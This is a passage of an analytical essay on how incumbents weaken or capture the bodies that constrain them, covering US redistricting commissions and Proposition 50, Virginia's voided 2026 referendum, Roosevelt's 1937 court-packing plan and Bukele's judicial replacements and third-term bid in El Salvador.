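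The secretary draws 60 Democrats, 60 Republicans and 80 others from the qualified applicants, weighting the draw so that each pool resembles the state's population. Half of each pool normally comes from people who answered a random mailing, which limits what a party can gain by urging its activists to apply. The four legislative leaders may then each strike five names. A second draw fills the 13 seats with four Democrats, four Republicans and five others.

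The constitution also lets commissioners remove a colleague, but only if ten of them agree and only for neglect, gross misconduct or inability to serve. A random draw from the same pool fills the vacancy, so nobody who engineers a removal can choose the replacement. The legislature must give the commission at least a quarter of what it gives the secretary of state's office from the general budget, and the commission can sue for more.

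Legislative leaders can still concentrate their strikes, so one party's two leaders could remove ten of the 80 unaffiliated applicants, whose group holds the balance of power on the commission. The secretary of state, who runs both draws, is an elected partisan, though district lines do not affect that office's statewide election. Legislators can also try to abolish the commission. Two Republicans proposed this in the Michigan Legislature's *House Joint Resolution L* (2024), but it did not pass. Such an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers and voter approval.

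### Virginia: legislators on the commission

Virginia's commission has eight legislators and eight citizens, under the section of the Constitution of Virginia titled *Virginia Redistricting Commission*. The four party leaders in the two chambers each appoint two of the legislators. They also nominate all the citizen members. Each leader submits a list of at least 16 citizens, and five retired judges choose two from each list. The leaders pick four of those judges, and those four pick the fifth.

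Incumbents can also stop the commission from approving a map. A congressional map needs the votes of six of the eight legislators and six of the eight citizens, so any three legislators can block it, and each party has four legislators on the commission. A state Senate map needs the votes of three of the commission's four senators, so the two senators from either party can block it. An approved map then goes to the full legislature, the General Assembly, which can reject it but not amend it.

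| | California | Michigan | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 14 citizens | 13 citizens | 8 legislators and 8 citizens |
| Leaders' part in selection | Strike up to 24 of 60 names | Strike up to 20 of 200 names | Appoint the legislators and nominate the citizens |
| Votes needed for a congressional map | 9, with at least 3 from each group | 7, with at least 2 from each group | 6 legislators and 6 citizens, then the General Assembly |
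| If members cannot agree | The state Supreme Court appoints experts to draw the map | Members rank one another's plans, and a random draw decides if no plan qualifies | The state Supreme Court draws the map |

Michigan's last resort is a lottery, so neither party has a reason to stall unless it prefers a random choice to a compromise. Virginia's last resort is the state Supreme Court, whose justices the General Assembly elects, and a party that expects a sympathetic court may do better by refusing to agree.

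Virginia's commission deadlocked in its first year, 2021. The Supreme Court of Virginia then unanimously adopted maps drawn by two experts, one chosen from each party's nominees. The Republican nominee was Sean Trende, the analyst who later estimated the effects of the 2025 and 2026 maps. The commissions in California and Michigan have both adopted their own maps.

### How the maps performed

The clearest change in California is that seats switch party more often. The legislature's 2001 map protected incumbents of both parties, and only one of the 53 congressional districts switched party over the next five elections. In 2006 Democrats gained about 30 House seats nationally but only one in California. In 2018, with districts drawn by the commission, they gained 40 nationally and seven in California. The commission doesn't account for all of this difference, because suburban voters had also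 moved towards Democrats by then and the state had changed its primary system.

In 2018, Michigan Democrats won more votes than Republicans for both chambers of the legislature, but Republicans kept both majorities under maps that Republican legislators had drawn. In 2022, under the commission's maps, Democrats narrowly won both chambers. Republicans won back the House in 2024.

Justice Kelsey (2026) noted in *Scott v. McDougle* that the Princeton Gerrymandering Project, a university group that grades maps, gave Virginia's 2021 maps an overall A and found no partisan advantage. The court had adopted those maps itself, but the grade came from an outside group. Voters could also still change the result under the old map. Democrats held six of the 11 congressional seats and flipped two more in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Virginia Democrats Won't Rule Out New Maps* (2026).

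Each of these comparisons covers one state and a few elections, so none isolates the commission's effect. They are consistent with what Kenny and colleagues found about close races and what Coriale and colleagues found about the seats a party can gain by drawing the map. A commission at least removes the mapmaker with the strongest reason to seek safe or extra seats.

In December 2023 three federal judges unanimously held that Michigan's commission, though independent of legislators, had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by relying too heavily on race in drawing 13 Detroit-area districts. The commission redrew the lines, and the court approved its new Senate map in July 2024 for use in 2026 (Ballotpedia (2025)).

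### Proposition 50

When Trump urged Texas to redraw its map in July 2025, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that "two can play that game". On 21 August the Democratic legislature called a special election on Proposition 50, a constitutional amendment to replace the commission's congressional map with the legislature's own. The new map was designed to give Democrats five extra seats, the same number that Republicans sought in Texas.

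Voters approved it on 4 November by 64.4 percent to 35.6 percent. Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle?* (2026) attributes the margin largely to hostility to Trump and to Newsom's success in presenting the measure as a defence of fair elections. The map covers the elections of 2026, 2028 and 2030, after which the commission is to resume its work.

Republicans sued the next day, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge, claiming that the map impermissibly favoured Hispanic voters. The Supreme Court let the state use the map in February 2026 (Lieb, 2026, *A state-by-state guide to the redistricting fight*).

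California's Democrats used the fifth lever, taking away one of the commission's powers. The safeguards around its membership made no difference, because nobody removed a commissioner or tampered with the draw used to select them.

### Virginia's referendum

Virginia Democrats followed with an amendment to temporarily suspend the commission's control of the congressional map. It would have let the General Assembly redraw the map in response to states that had redrawn theirs outside the usual cycle. The Assembly's new map was meant to turn a 6–5 delegation into a 10–1 Democratic one.

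Virginia's constitution requires the General Assembly to approve an amendment twice, with a general election for the House of Delegates, its lower house, in between. Voters then decide on the amendment. The legal dispute was about the order of events, and Levitt traces it through the courts in *McDougle v. Nardo*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Early voting begins for the House of Delegates |
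| 31 October 2025 | The General Assembly approves the amendment for the first time |
| 4 November 2025 | Election Day |
| Early 2026 | The General Assembly approves the amendment again and passes the new map |
| 27 January 2026 | A trial court rules the process invalid |
| 13 February 2026 | The state Supreme Court allows the referendum to go ahead during the appeal |
| 21 April 2026 | Voting ends, with 51.7 percent in favour and 48.3 percent against |
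| 8 May 2026 | The state Supreme Court voids the result by four votes to three |
| 15 May 2026 | The US Supreme Court refuses to intervene |

Kelsey, writing for the majority, reasoned that the election had begun with early voting. More than 1.3 million people, about 40 percent of those who took part, had voted before the Assembly first approved the amendment, so they had lost the chance to vote against delegates who supported it. Chief Justice Cleo Powell dissented, writing that state law defines a general election as a single day in November and that the Assembly had acted before that day. She added that the majority's definition could disrupt trials for 90 days a year, because Virginia's constitution protects voters from having to attend court during an election. The majority explained the rule's purpose better, though Powell's reading fits the statute more closely.

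The court waited until after the referendum to rule because the state's own lawyers had insisted on it. The Democratic attorney general, Jay Jones, nevertheless accused it of silencing voters, while the Democratic Speaker, Don Scott, said he respected the decision (Axios, *Virginia Supreme Court throws out redistricting referendum results* (2026)). A week later the US Supreme Court refused to intervene, ending the Democrats' hopes of using the new map that year (Totenberg and Sobel, *Supreme Court is death knell for Virginia's Democratic-friendly congressional map* (2026)). The state court's ruling also restored a map that the court itself had adopted, which made its role as judge of the dispute awkward, though it based the ruling on dates and not on the merits of either map.

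Virginia's rule gave its commission a protection that California's lacked, because legislators must face an election before they can change the constitution. The rule is still weaker than a *delayed effect*, under which a change to a reviewing body applies only after the next renewal decision. If the Assembly had first voted before early voting opened, its map could still have governed the next congressional election.

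### Can one side hold back alone?

Defenders of both measures argued that Democrats could not leave their maps to neutral bodies while Republicans drew theirs for advantage. A simple model shows when this argument holds. Suppose each of two parties can take *g* seats from the other by redrawing the states it controls. Each also considers redrawing as bad as losing *c* seats, because it dislikes gerrymandering or fears that voters will punish it. The entries give party A's payoff, then party B's.

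| | B holds back | B redraws |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −*g*, *g* − *c* |
| A redraws | *g* − *c*, −*g* | −*c*, −*c* |

If *c* is smaller than *g*, each party does better by redrawing, whatever the other does. With *g* = 5 and *c* = 2, redrawing gets A 3 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −2 instead of −5 if B redraws. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties redraw and end up at −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither redrew. If *c* is larger than *g*, each party holds back even if the other redraws.

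The events of 2025 fit the first case in some states and the second in others. Newsom's warning of retaliation did not deter Texas. But Indiana's Republican senators rejected their party's map, and in Maryland the Democratic Senate president, Bill Ferguson, blocked a plan aimed at the state's only Republican seat. The Indiana plan would have added two seats and the Maryland plan one, so *g* was small, and enough senators in those chambers thought the gain did not justify the harm. One-sided restraint is therefore fragile, especially where a party controls a large state and could gain several seats at once, but it does not always collapse.

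The model also treats the parties as the only players. Even if the parties' gains cancel out nationally, Republican voters in California and Democratic voters in Texas still lose representatives they would otherwise have elected.

Supporters of Proposition 50 could reply that incumbents did not choose their own judges, because voters agreed to the change. This reply is strong because Californians, unlike Texans, got a vote, and they could see the replacement map before they decided. They had also created the commission by popular vote, so they were entitled to suspend it the same way.

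Turnout is a weak objection. Half of California's registered voters took part, according to the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Shirley N. Weber, Ph.D., has certified the results* (2025), so just under a third of them voted yes, but many elected officials have no larger mandate. A more serious objection is that the majority voted to reduce the minority's representation. In Virginia, Kelsey noted, the party that won about 47 percent of the congressional vote in 2024 would have held 9 percent of the seats. A statewide majority can authorise this, but it cannot give consent for the voters who lose representation.

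On balance, voters' consent is a good answer to the charge of self-dealing in California and a weaker one in Virginia, though it does not make the map fair in either state. California's measure passed by a wide margin. Virginia's passed by 3.4 points, on a ballot question about whether to "restore fairness" to the coming elections. Virginians had also approved their commission less than six years earlier, and that ballot question spelled out who would sit on it and what would happen if the commission failed, as Ballotpedia's *Virginia Redistricting Commission Amendment (2020)* shows.

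The temporary terms also do not remove the original problem. If Texas legislators can still draw their state's map for partisan advantage in 2031, California's Democrats will have the same reason to keep the commission from drawing California's map.

### A rule for every state

A rule that bound both parties would change their incentives. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate congressional elections. *The Gerrymandering Arms Race Is Breaking Democracy—and Congress Knows It* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House caucus wants to stop states from repeatedly redrawing their maps. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become Speaker, has gone further, promising that the House will pass a ban on gerrymandering within a year.

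Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster (News From The States' *Voting rights, anti-gerrymandering bills on Dem speaker-to-be’s to-do list* (2026)). The bill would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. A narrower rule against mid-decade redrawing might attract more Republicans, but it would leave the latest maps in place until after the 2030 census unless it also undid them. If Congress relied on its power over congressional elections, neither the bill nor the narrower rule would apply to state legislators' own districts.

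Even without a law, the contest may subside for a while. The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos told Lee (2026), in *What Democrats’ Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle*, that Republicans may be more reluctant to redraw after their losses. There is also some historical support for this, since the incoming Democratic majority is large and Brookings found that mid-decade redrawing was most common when House majorities were thin and changed hands often, as in the late nineteenth century. Ohio redrew its districts seven times between 1878 and 1892.

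Leading Virginia Democrats have nevertheless not ruled out another attempt. The General Assembly would have to approve an amendment again after the November 2027 House of Delegates election, then wait at least 90 days before putting it to the voters. That would leave time for a new map before the November 2028 congressional election.

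## Roosevelt's 1937 plan to enlarge the Supreme Court

On 5 February 1937, President Franklin D. Roosevelt asked Congress for the power to add up to six justices to the US Supreme Court. His plan needed only an ordinary Act of Congress, whereas the plans in California and Virginia needed the voters' approval. The Court had struck down several parts of the New Deal, his programme of economic recovery and regulation, but it was not deciding whether he stayed in office. He had won re-election in a landslide three months earlier. The episode is therefore evidence about adding seats and what can stop it, but not about an incumbent saving his own office.

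### A number set by statute

The Constitution does not fix the number of Supreme Court justices, so Congress sets it by statute. By 1937 Congress had changed the number seven times (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary*, 1937).

| Year | Justices | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | 6 | Congress sets up the Court |
| 1801 | 5, from the next vacancy | Congress relieves the justices of trial work; Thomas Jefferson's supporters suspect a wish to deny him an appointment |
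| 1802 | 6 | Jefferson's side restores the seat |
| 1807 | 7 | Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee need a judicial circuit |
| 1837 | 9 | New western states need circuits |
| 1863 | 10 | The Pacific coast needs a circuit |
| 1866 | 7, as seats fall vacant | Congress denies President Andrew Johnson any appointments |
| 1869 | 9 | Ulysses Grant has succeeded Johnson |

Roosevelt cited these changes to present his own as routine. The committee answered that those of 1807, 1837 and 1863 had followed the growth of the country, because justices also tried cases in regional circuits and more states meant more circuits. That explanation is convincing for those years but not for 1866, when Congress shrank the Court to keep a president it distrusted from filling seats. But even the 1866 law removed no sitting justice and created no new seats, so it was a poor precedent for Roosevelt's bill.

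### The bill and its official purpose

The bill covered all federal courts. The president would appoint an extra judge whenever a sitting judge had reached 70, had served at least ten years and had not resigned or retired within six months. Each appointment would permanently enlarge the court, but the Supreme Court could have no more than 15 justices, and no more than 50 judges could be added across all courts. Six of the nine justices were over 70.

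Roosevelt (1937), in his *Message to Congress on the Reorganization of the Judicial Branch*, presented the plan as a way to reduce delays in the courts. The Supreme Court had refused to hear 717 of the 867 petitions it received in a year, and judges over 70 held 25 of the 237 permanent federal judgeships. He argued that the courts needed a "constant infusion of new blood" and noted that the civil service already made people retire at 70.

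The committee found little connection between the remedy and the complaint. Only ten of the judges over 70 sat in the district courts, which hold trials, and the courts with the oldest judges had the best records for getting through their cases. The limit of 15 justices also meant that the bill could bring new members onto the Court only once. The bill did not guarantee that new judges would be young, because a president could appoint a novice one month short of 70, and the rule would not apply to him until he had served ten years.

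Roosevelt gave a franker reason in a national address on 9 March, saying the country had to "save the Constitution from the Court and the Court from itself".

### How many new seats make a majority

As on the panel of five, an incumbent must add more friendly members than the number of votes by which it trails. If *f* of a court's *n* members are friendly and the rest are hostile, it trails by (*n* − *f*) − *f* votes, so the number of new seats, *k*, must satisfy

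*k* > *n* − 2*f*

On a court of nine, this gives:

| Friendly members at the start | New seats needed | Resulting majority |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6–5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7–6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8–7 |
| 1 | 8 | 9–8 |

With six new allies on the Court, Roosevelt would have needed the votes of only two sitting justices for a majority. He could usually rely on three: Louis Brandeis, Benjamin Cardozo and Harlan Stone. Four conservatives usually opposed him, and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Justice Owen Roberts were the swing votes. Even if both sided with the conservatives, the six new votes would have turned a 3–6 defeat into a 9–6 win.

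Even six new justices who sided with Roosevelt could not have reversed every ruling against his laws. The Court had unanimously struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central New Deal law, so the enlarged Court would still have held it void by nine votes to six. The committee counted 11 laws from Roosevelt's first term that the Court had struck down in whole or in part, only four of them with three or more justices dissenting.

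A hostile justice who retired would have helped Roosevelt more than one who stayed, because replacing an opponent shifts the margin by two votes rather than the one gained by adding a seat. Roosevelt would have benefited from the bill either way, and its supporters did not hide this. The attorney general told the committee that if the justices thought six additions would harm the Court, they could avoid them by resigning.

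### Defeat in the Senate

Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, and the plan was an ordinary bill, so it did not need the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional amendment. But the decisive resistance came from within Roosevelt's own party. Burton Wheeler, a progressive Democrat, led the opposition, and Hughes undercut the administration's case by writing to the committee that the Court was keeping up with its work.

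Meanwhile the Court began ruling for the government. On 29 March it upheld Washington state's minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, although it had rejected a similar New York law the year before. In April it upheld the National Labor Relations Act, which protected trade unions, and in May the Social Security Act.

On 18 May the committee voted ten to eight against the bill, with seven Democrats among the ten. Willis Van Devanter, one of the four conservatives, announced his retirement the same day. The Southland Times' *Roosevelt’s Plan Decried* (1937) reported that even some of Roosevelt's warmest supporters conceded this would give him the liberal majority he wanted, by six to three. Congress had passed a law in March that let justices retire on full pay, which may have done more to bring about Van Devanter's retirement than the threat of extra colleagues.

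Van Devanter's departure also exposed a flaw in the bill. It left five justices over 70 instead of six, which lowered the Court's maximum size from 15 to 14 and allowed seven-to-seven ties. The committee objected that the Court's size would depend on when its oldest members chose to leave rather than on a decision by Congress.

The Judiciary Committee's report, published in June, asked the Senate to reject the bill "so emphatically" that nobody would propose anything like it again. Its best argument was that if one Congress could add justices to uphold minimum wages, a later Congress could add more to help employers cut them. This held whether or not the Court had been right about the New Deal. The report argued that those who wanted younger judges should amend the Constitution to set fixed terms or a retirement age.

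Supporters replied that the bill would "unpack" a Court whose reactionary members were defying the majority of voters. They had a real grievance, since no seat had opened in Roosevelt's first term, and life tenure meant that vacancies depended on when justices died or chose to leave. But this was a better argument for appointing justices on a regular schedule than for appointing six at once.

The Senate majority leader, Joseph Robinson, tried to rescue the plan with a compromise that would have allowed one extra justice a year, and only for sitting justices over 75. He died on 14 July. On 22 July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it. Roosevelt settled for a smaller reform of court procedure, which he approved in his *Memorandum Approving a Bill for Judicial Reform* (1937).

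### Did the threat change a justice's vote?

According to popular history, Roosevelt's plan was defeated but still brought a victory, because Roberts gave way to save the Court from the bill. Roberts had voted against New York's minimum wage and then supplied the fifth vote to uphold Washington's, a change that became known as "the switch in time that saved nine".

Ho and Quinn (2010), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, tested whether he had really changed. They collected every divided decision from early 1932 to mid-1941, 334 cases in all, and placed the justices on a single line from left to right according to how often they voted together. In their model, the probability that justice *j* joins the majority in case *k* is

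Φ(*β*ₖ*θ*ⱼ − *α*ₖ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the justice's position on the line, and *α*ₖ reflects how many justices dissented. The size of *β*ₖ measures how sharply the case divided left from right, and its sign gives the side that won. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A case with an odd coalition gets a *β*ₖ near zero, so it has little effect on where the model places the justices.

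Ho and Quinn then estimated separate positions for Roberts before and after *Parrish*. The second was far to the left of the first, close to Brandeis's. The raw votes show the same break. The table gives the share of divided cases in which Roberts sided with all three liberals or with all four conservatives. A term begins in October, so the 1936 term ran into the summer of 1937.

| Term | Divided cases | With all three liberals | With all four conservatives |
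|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (part) | 12 | 75% | 25% |
| 1932 | 29 | 48% | 41% |
| 1933 | 27 | 37% | 52% |
| 1934 | 22 | 23% | 64% |
| 1935 | 28 | 18% | 68% |
| 1936 | 33 | 73% | 18% |

Roberts did switch abruptly, after several years of drifting the other way, but the dates do not fit the popular story that he was responding to Roosevelt's plan. The justices voted on *Parrish* in private on 19 December 1936, seven weeks before Roosevelt announced the plan. They split four to four because Stone was ill, and everyone expected him to side with the liberals when he returned. The Court then delayed its decision until late March to avoid appearing to give in.

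Ho and Quinn tested every possible date for the break and found that the most likely one was near the start of the 1936 term, around the time of Roosevelt's re-election. That timing is consistent with a response to the landslide or to Congress's already growing hostility towards the Court. It rules out the bill as the cause of Roberts's vote in *Parrish*. The bill may still have influenced the labour and social security decisions, which came after its announcement, although Roberts's voting had already shifted by then.

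The study did not test why Roberts moved. Some historians attribute the move to better-drafted laws and better government lawyers. Ho and Quinn point out that replacing the government's chief advocate before the Court in March 1935 had no visible effect on Roberts, and that he seems to have drifted back to the right after 1937. They are less sure about the drift because so many of his colleagues left in those years that the model has few fixed points to measure him against.

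Kosař and Šipulová cite the switch as a typical example of political pressure on sitting judges. The 1936 election may have put such pressure on the justices, but Roosevelt's bill came too late to explain the vote that made the switch famous.

### Vacancies, and three kinds of court-packing

Roosevelt got his majority by waiting for vacancies. Five new justices joined the Court within three Court terms, and by the end of 1941 he had appointed seven of the nine. Ho and Quinn attribute the Court's long-term change overwhelmingly to these appointments. Roberts soon became its most conservative member, so it hardly mattered whether his own shift lasted. The committee had advised waiting for "orderly but inevitable change of personnel", which came quickly in this case. A president with younger opponents on the bench might never have gained a majority this way.

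Because Roosevelt filled those seats under the existing rules, Kosař and Šipulová do not count the appointments as court-packing. Other countries have used all three of their irregular strategies. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government expanded Turkey's Constitutional Court from 11 members to 17 (*enlarging*), Brazil cut its highest court from 16 to 11 (*emptying*), and in 1977 Bangladesh lowered its judges' retirement age from 65 to 62 with immediate effect, which removed several justices (*swapping*).

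Roosevelt's bill would have enlarged the Court if the older justices stayed, and let him replace any who left. A retirement age can instead exempt sitting judges. Britain introduced a retirement age of 75 in 1959 but applied it only to new judges, so Lord Denning, the last judge with life tenure, could stay until 1982, when he was 83.

Later cases support the committee's warning that when one side enlarges a court, it encourages the other to do the same. Of the laws Kosař and Šipulová found that reduced the size of a court, almost all reversed an earlier expansion. Argentina's Supreme Court went from five judges to seven in 1958, back to five in 1966, up to nine under Menem, and back to five in 2006.

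### Proposals in 2026

The US Supreme Court has had nine seats since 1869. In May 2026, Al Green, a Texas Democrat, introduced a House bill that would raise the number to 13, as earlier bills in 2021 and 2023 would have done (Supreme 13's *Legislation to Expand the Supreme Court*). The Court's current makeup explains the choice of 13. Democratic presidents appointed three of the nine justices, so Democratic appointees would need four more seats to outnumber the other six.

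House Republicans responded by proposing a constitutional amendment to cap the Court at nine justices, as News From The States' *9 justices on the Supreme Court or 13?* (2026) reported. It failed at the first stage in September, according to de Guzman's *How Democrats Are Pushing for a Supreme Court Overhaul* (2026). Support for changing the Court has spread beyond the Democrats' progressive wing, and CBS News' *Democrats could dust off plans for Supreme Court reforms* suggested that the party might revive its proposals after winning both chambers of Congress in November.

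Another proposal, which President Biden endorsed in 2024, would limit justices to 18-year terms, with a new appointment every two years. This would give every president two appointments per four-year term and remove the grievance that Roosevelt's supporters had in 1937. Lawyers disagree about whether Congress could impose such terms by statute, because the Constitution lets federal judges serve "during good behaviour". The 1937 committee thought that fixed terms required an amendment.

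Congress still needs only a statute to enlarge the Court, but a Senate filibuster or, until January 2029, Trump's veto could block it, as either could block a ban on gerrymandering. Enlargement would also affect who holds power more directly than Roosevelt's plan did, because the present Court has decided in *Callais* and other cases which district maps states may use. Thirteen seats would not be a stable number, because a later Republican government facing a 7–6 Democratic majority could reverse that majority by adding two seats.

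## El Salvador's replaced judges and the re-election ruling

El Salvador's constitution barred Nayib Bukele from a second consecutive term, and the five judges of the Constitutional Chamber had the final say on what that ban meant. He needed a friendlier court to run again, whereas Roosevelt wanted one to protect his laws and had already won re-election without it. Salvadoran voters still chose the president, but the judges decided whether Bukele could be on the ballot, which makes this the most direct of the court cases. Olmedo's *From Term Limits to No Limits* (2025) gives most of the dates.

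| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, wins 56 of the Assembly's 84 seats |
| 1 May 2021 | The new Assembly dismisses and replaces the five judges and the attorney general |
| 3 September 2021 | The new judges rule that a sitting president may run for a second term |
| February 2024 | Bukele wins re-election |
| 29 April 2024 | The outgoing Assembly votes to make the constitution easier to amend |
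| January 2025 | The next Assembly ratifies that change |
| 31 July 2025 | The Assembly approves and ratifies indefinite re-election on the same day |
| 20 November 2026 | The electoral tribunal registers Bukele's candidacy for a third term |
| 28 February 2027 | Date set for the election |

### Six articles against re-election

El Salvador has restricted consecutive presidential terms since 1841. The dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez kept the ban in his 1939 constitution but added an exception for himself, "on this one occasion only". He needed another exception in 1944, and his regime collapsed that year.

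The constitution of 1983, which is still in force, originally protected the ban in six places:

- Article 75 took away the citizenship rights of anyone who promoted a president's re-election.
- Article 88 calls alternation in the presidency indispensable to the system of government and makes insurrection a duty if a president violates it.
- Article 131 tells the Assembly not to recognise a president who stays on after the term ends.
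- Article 152 disqualified any candidate who had been president for more than six months in "the period immediately prior", or at any time in the six months before the new term began.
- Article 154 set a term of five years and forbade the president to stay even one more day.
- Article 248 forbids amending the provisions on alternation.

In 2014 the Constitutional Chamber ruled that a former president had to sit out two full terms, or ten years, before running again. It confirmed this in 2020.

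### Replacing the judges

Bukele was already in conflict with the Assembly and the court. In February 2020 he entered the Assembly with armed soldiers to demand approval of a security loan. When the Constitutional Chamber ruled against some of his pandemic measures, he said that five people would not decide the deaths of hundreds of thousands of Salvadorans.

Under a 1991 amendment, the Assembly could dismiss judges only by a two-thirds vote and for a cause specified by law, as Hernández (2025) explains in *Presidential reelection and unconstitutional mutations in El Salvador*. Nuevas Ideas now had the votes, but no Assembly had ever passed the law listing the causes. The new majority took this to mean that it could dismiss judges for any reason, including a political one. Hernández concludes instead that without such a law the Assembly could not dismiss any judge. His reading is much stronger,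 because the majority's would make the requirement of a legal cause meaningless.

The Assembly gave the judges no prior hearing and ignored the constitutional procedure for choosing their successors. It removed the attorney general the same day. He had been investigating officials for corruption and for negotiating with gangs, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch. The majority had replaced, in one session, both the judges who would rule on Bukele's eligibility and a prosecutor who might have produced evidence against his government.

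### Who counts as a candidate?

The re-election ruling came in a case against Nancy Marichel Díaz de Martínez, a politician who had supported Bukele's re-election in a February 2021 interview. Enrique Anaya, a constitutional lawyer, asked the court to strip her of her citizenship rights under Article 75. The old judges accepted the case. Their replacements dismissed it for lack of evidence, which should have ended the matter, but they also issued a binding interpretation of Article 152.

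The judges reasoned that the article restricts who may be a candidate, not who may be president. A person seeking the term that began in 2024 would be a candidate during the 2019–2024 term, so "the period immediately prior" was 2014–2019, when Bukele was not president.

| Term sought | Whom the 2014 ruling barred | Whom the 2021 ruling barred | Could Bukele run under the 2021 ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|
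| From 2024 | The presidents of 2014–19 and 2019–24 | The president of 2014–19 | Yes |
| From 2029 | The presidents of 2019–24 and 2024–29 | The president of 2019–24 | No |

To comply with the rule about the last six months, Bukele took leave from the presidency in December 2023.

Hernández calls the distinction artificial, because a president who runs again is a candidate for the next term. Term limits exist partly because a sitting president has advantages over any challenger, so it is perverse that the new reading restrained Bukele's predecessor and left Bukele free to run. The new reading is also hard to reconcile with Article 88.

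The judges also appealed to popular sovereignty, arguing that voters should decide whether a president deserved a second term. To justify departing from the 2014 ruling, they noted that "the composition of this court has changed in its entirety". Courts sometimes overrule themselves after new judges arrive, but the legislators who appointed these judges belonged to the party of the president who benefited from the ruling.

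### The rule of two legislatures

The ruling allowed Bukele only one more term, so a third term required changing the constitution. Under Article 248, one Assembly had to approve an amendment and the next had to ratify it. On 29 April 2024, days before its term ended, the Assembly approved an amendment that would let a single Assembly do both. The next Assembly ratified the change in January 2025.

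That followed the old procedure, but it gave voters no say on the proposal, because they had elected the new Assembly in February 2024, almost three months before the old one voted. El Salvador's rule required votes by two legislatures, but not an election between those votes. Virginia's rule does require an election in between, and the state's Supreme Court voided an amendment in 2026 over a similar timing problem.

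The Assembly made its most important use of the shorter procedure on 31 July 2025, when it approved indefinite re-election at about 8 p.m. and ratified it two hours later, with 57 of its 60 members in favour both times. An amendment still had to appear in the official gazette between the two votes. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) describes how Christian Guevara, the ruling party's leader in the Assembly, held up certificates of publication, although the latest issue on the gazette's website was a week old. No member of his party spoke in the debate on ratification.

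The Assembly removed the re-election ban from Article 152 and the penalty for promoting re-election from Article 75. It also lengthened the presidential term to six years and abolished the run-off, so a candidate can now win without a majority. A temporary clause moved the end of Bukele's current term from 2029 to 2027, when he can run for a six-year term.

The majority had kept the words in Article 248 that forbid amending the provisions on alternation. Olmedo argues that the July amendment therefore broke a limit that the same party had chosen to keep. The legal argument is strong, but the party appointed the court that would hear it.

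Under the old rule, the Assembly could have proposed the change in 2025 but not ratified it. Ratification would have waited for the Assembly due to take office in May 2027, giving opponents almost two years and a legislative election in which to stop the plan. Bukele could not have run for president in 2027. But if his party had kept its majority, the new Assembly could still have ratified the amendment in time for the presidential election due in 2029. Only a rule delaying the change until after that election would have kept him off the ballot.

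A delay in amending a constitution protects a limit only if the delay is itself hard to remove. Article 248 made alternation in the presidency unamendable but gave no such protection to the rule that two successive legislatures must approve an amendment. A party that controlled two successive Assemblies could use that procedure once to abolish the rule, and then pass amendments through a single Assembly whenever it liked.

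### The voters' choice

The ruling party said the July amendment would cut the cost of elections and bring stability. A more serious defence is that re-election still depends on the voters. Two Salvadoran analysts, René Martínez and Mauricio Rodríguez, argue in *Indefinite Presidential Reelection Does Not Disrupt the Alternation of Power* (El Salvador in English) that voters should decide whether power changes hands. Bukele has replied to critics that almost all countries have amended their constitutions.

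Bukele won more than four-fifths of the vote in 2024, and a poll by the Central American University in June 2026 put his approval at 80.5 percent. Homicides have fallen sharply since his government began mass arrests of suspected gang members in 2022. A term limit that removes a president most people want to keep does restrict their choice.

Jurists and human rights bodies answer that voters need protection from a president who can use the office to weaken future competition. In June 2021, three months before the Salvadoran ruling, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that indefinite re-election is incompatible with representative democracy and that no one has a human right to be re-elected. The opinion was not binding, but the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights cited it in a statement of concern after the July 2025 amendment. The US State Department had condemned the 2021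 ruling as unconstitutional, but Washington supported the amendment, according to media reports citing unnamed officials.

High approval is also weaker evidence when people are afraid to criticise the government. A 2025 survey cited by Olmedo found that 67.3 percent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in Bukele, while 57.9 percent thought they might suffer for criticising him or his government. That year the authorities arrested Anaya, the lawyer who had brought the case against Díaz de Martínez. Bukele would probably win a fair election now. The danger is that he could later lose support while still controlling the bodies that decide who may run and how the votes are counted.

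The government also held no referendum on the 2021 ruling or the 2025 amendment, so Salvadorans could respond only at an election in which the president was already allowed to stand. Californians, by contrast, voted on Proposition 50 before their new map took effect.

### Before the vote of February 2027

The Supreme Electoral Tribunal registered Bukele's candidacy after finding that he met the constitutional requirements, as 14ymedio's *El Tribunal Supremo oficializa la candidatura de Bukele* (2026) reports. The Assembly chose the tribunal's new president, Roxana Soriano, a ruling-party insider and a relative of the Assembly's president. *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (Colón and Ramazzini, 2026) describes other changes that favour the incumbents. The Assembly has shrunk from 84 seats to 60, and the state has refused to pay opposition parties their public funding.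 In May 2026 the Assembly reserved six of its seats for Salvadorans abroad, who had cast almost all their presidential votes for Bukele in 2024.

By August 2026 only two opposition parties, the left-wing FMLN and the right-wing Arena, had presidential candidates, and together they were expected to win less than 3 percent. But in a November poll only 55.1 percent backed the ruling party, Nuevas Ideas, while 41.2 percent named no party, according to The Rio Times' *Bukele's Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll* (2026). If Bukele wins and serves the full term, he will have been in power for 14 years by 2033, longer than Hernández Martínez.

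### Bolivia: a ruling that did not save Morales

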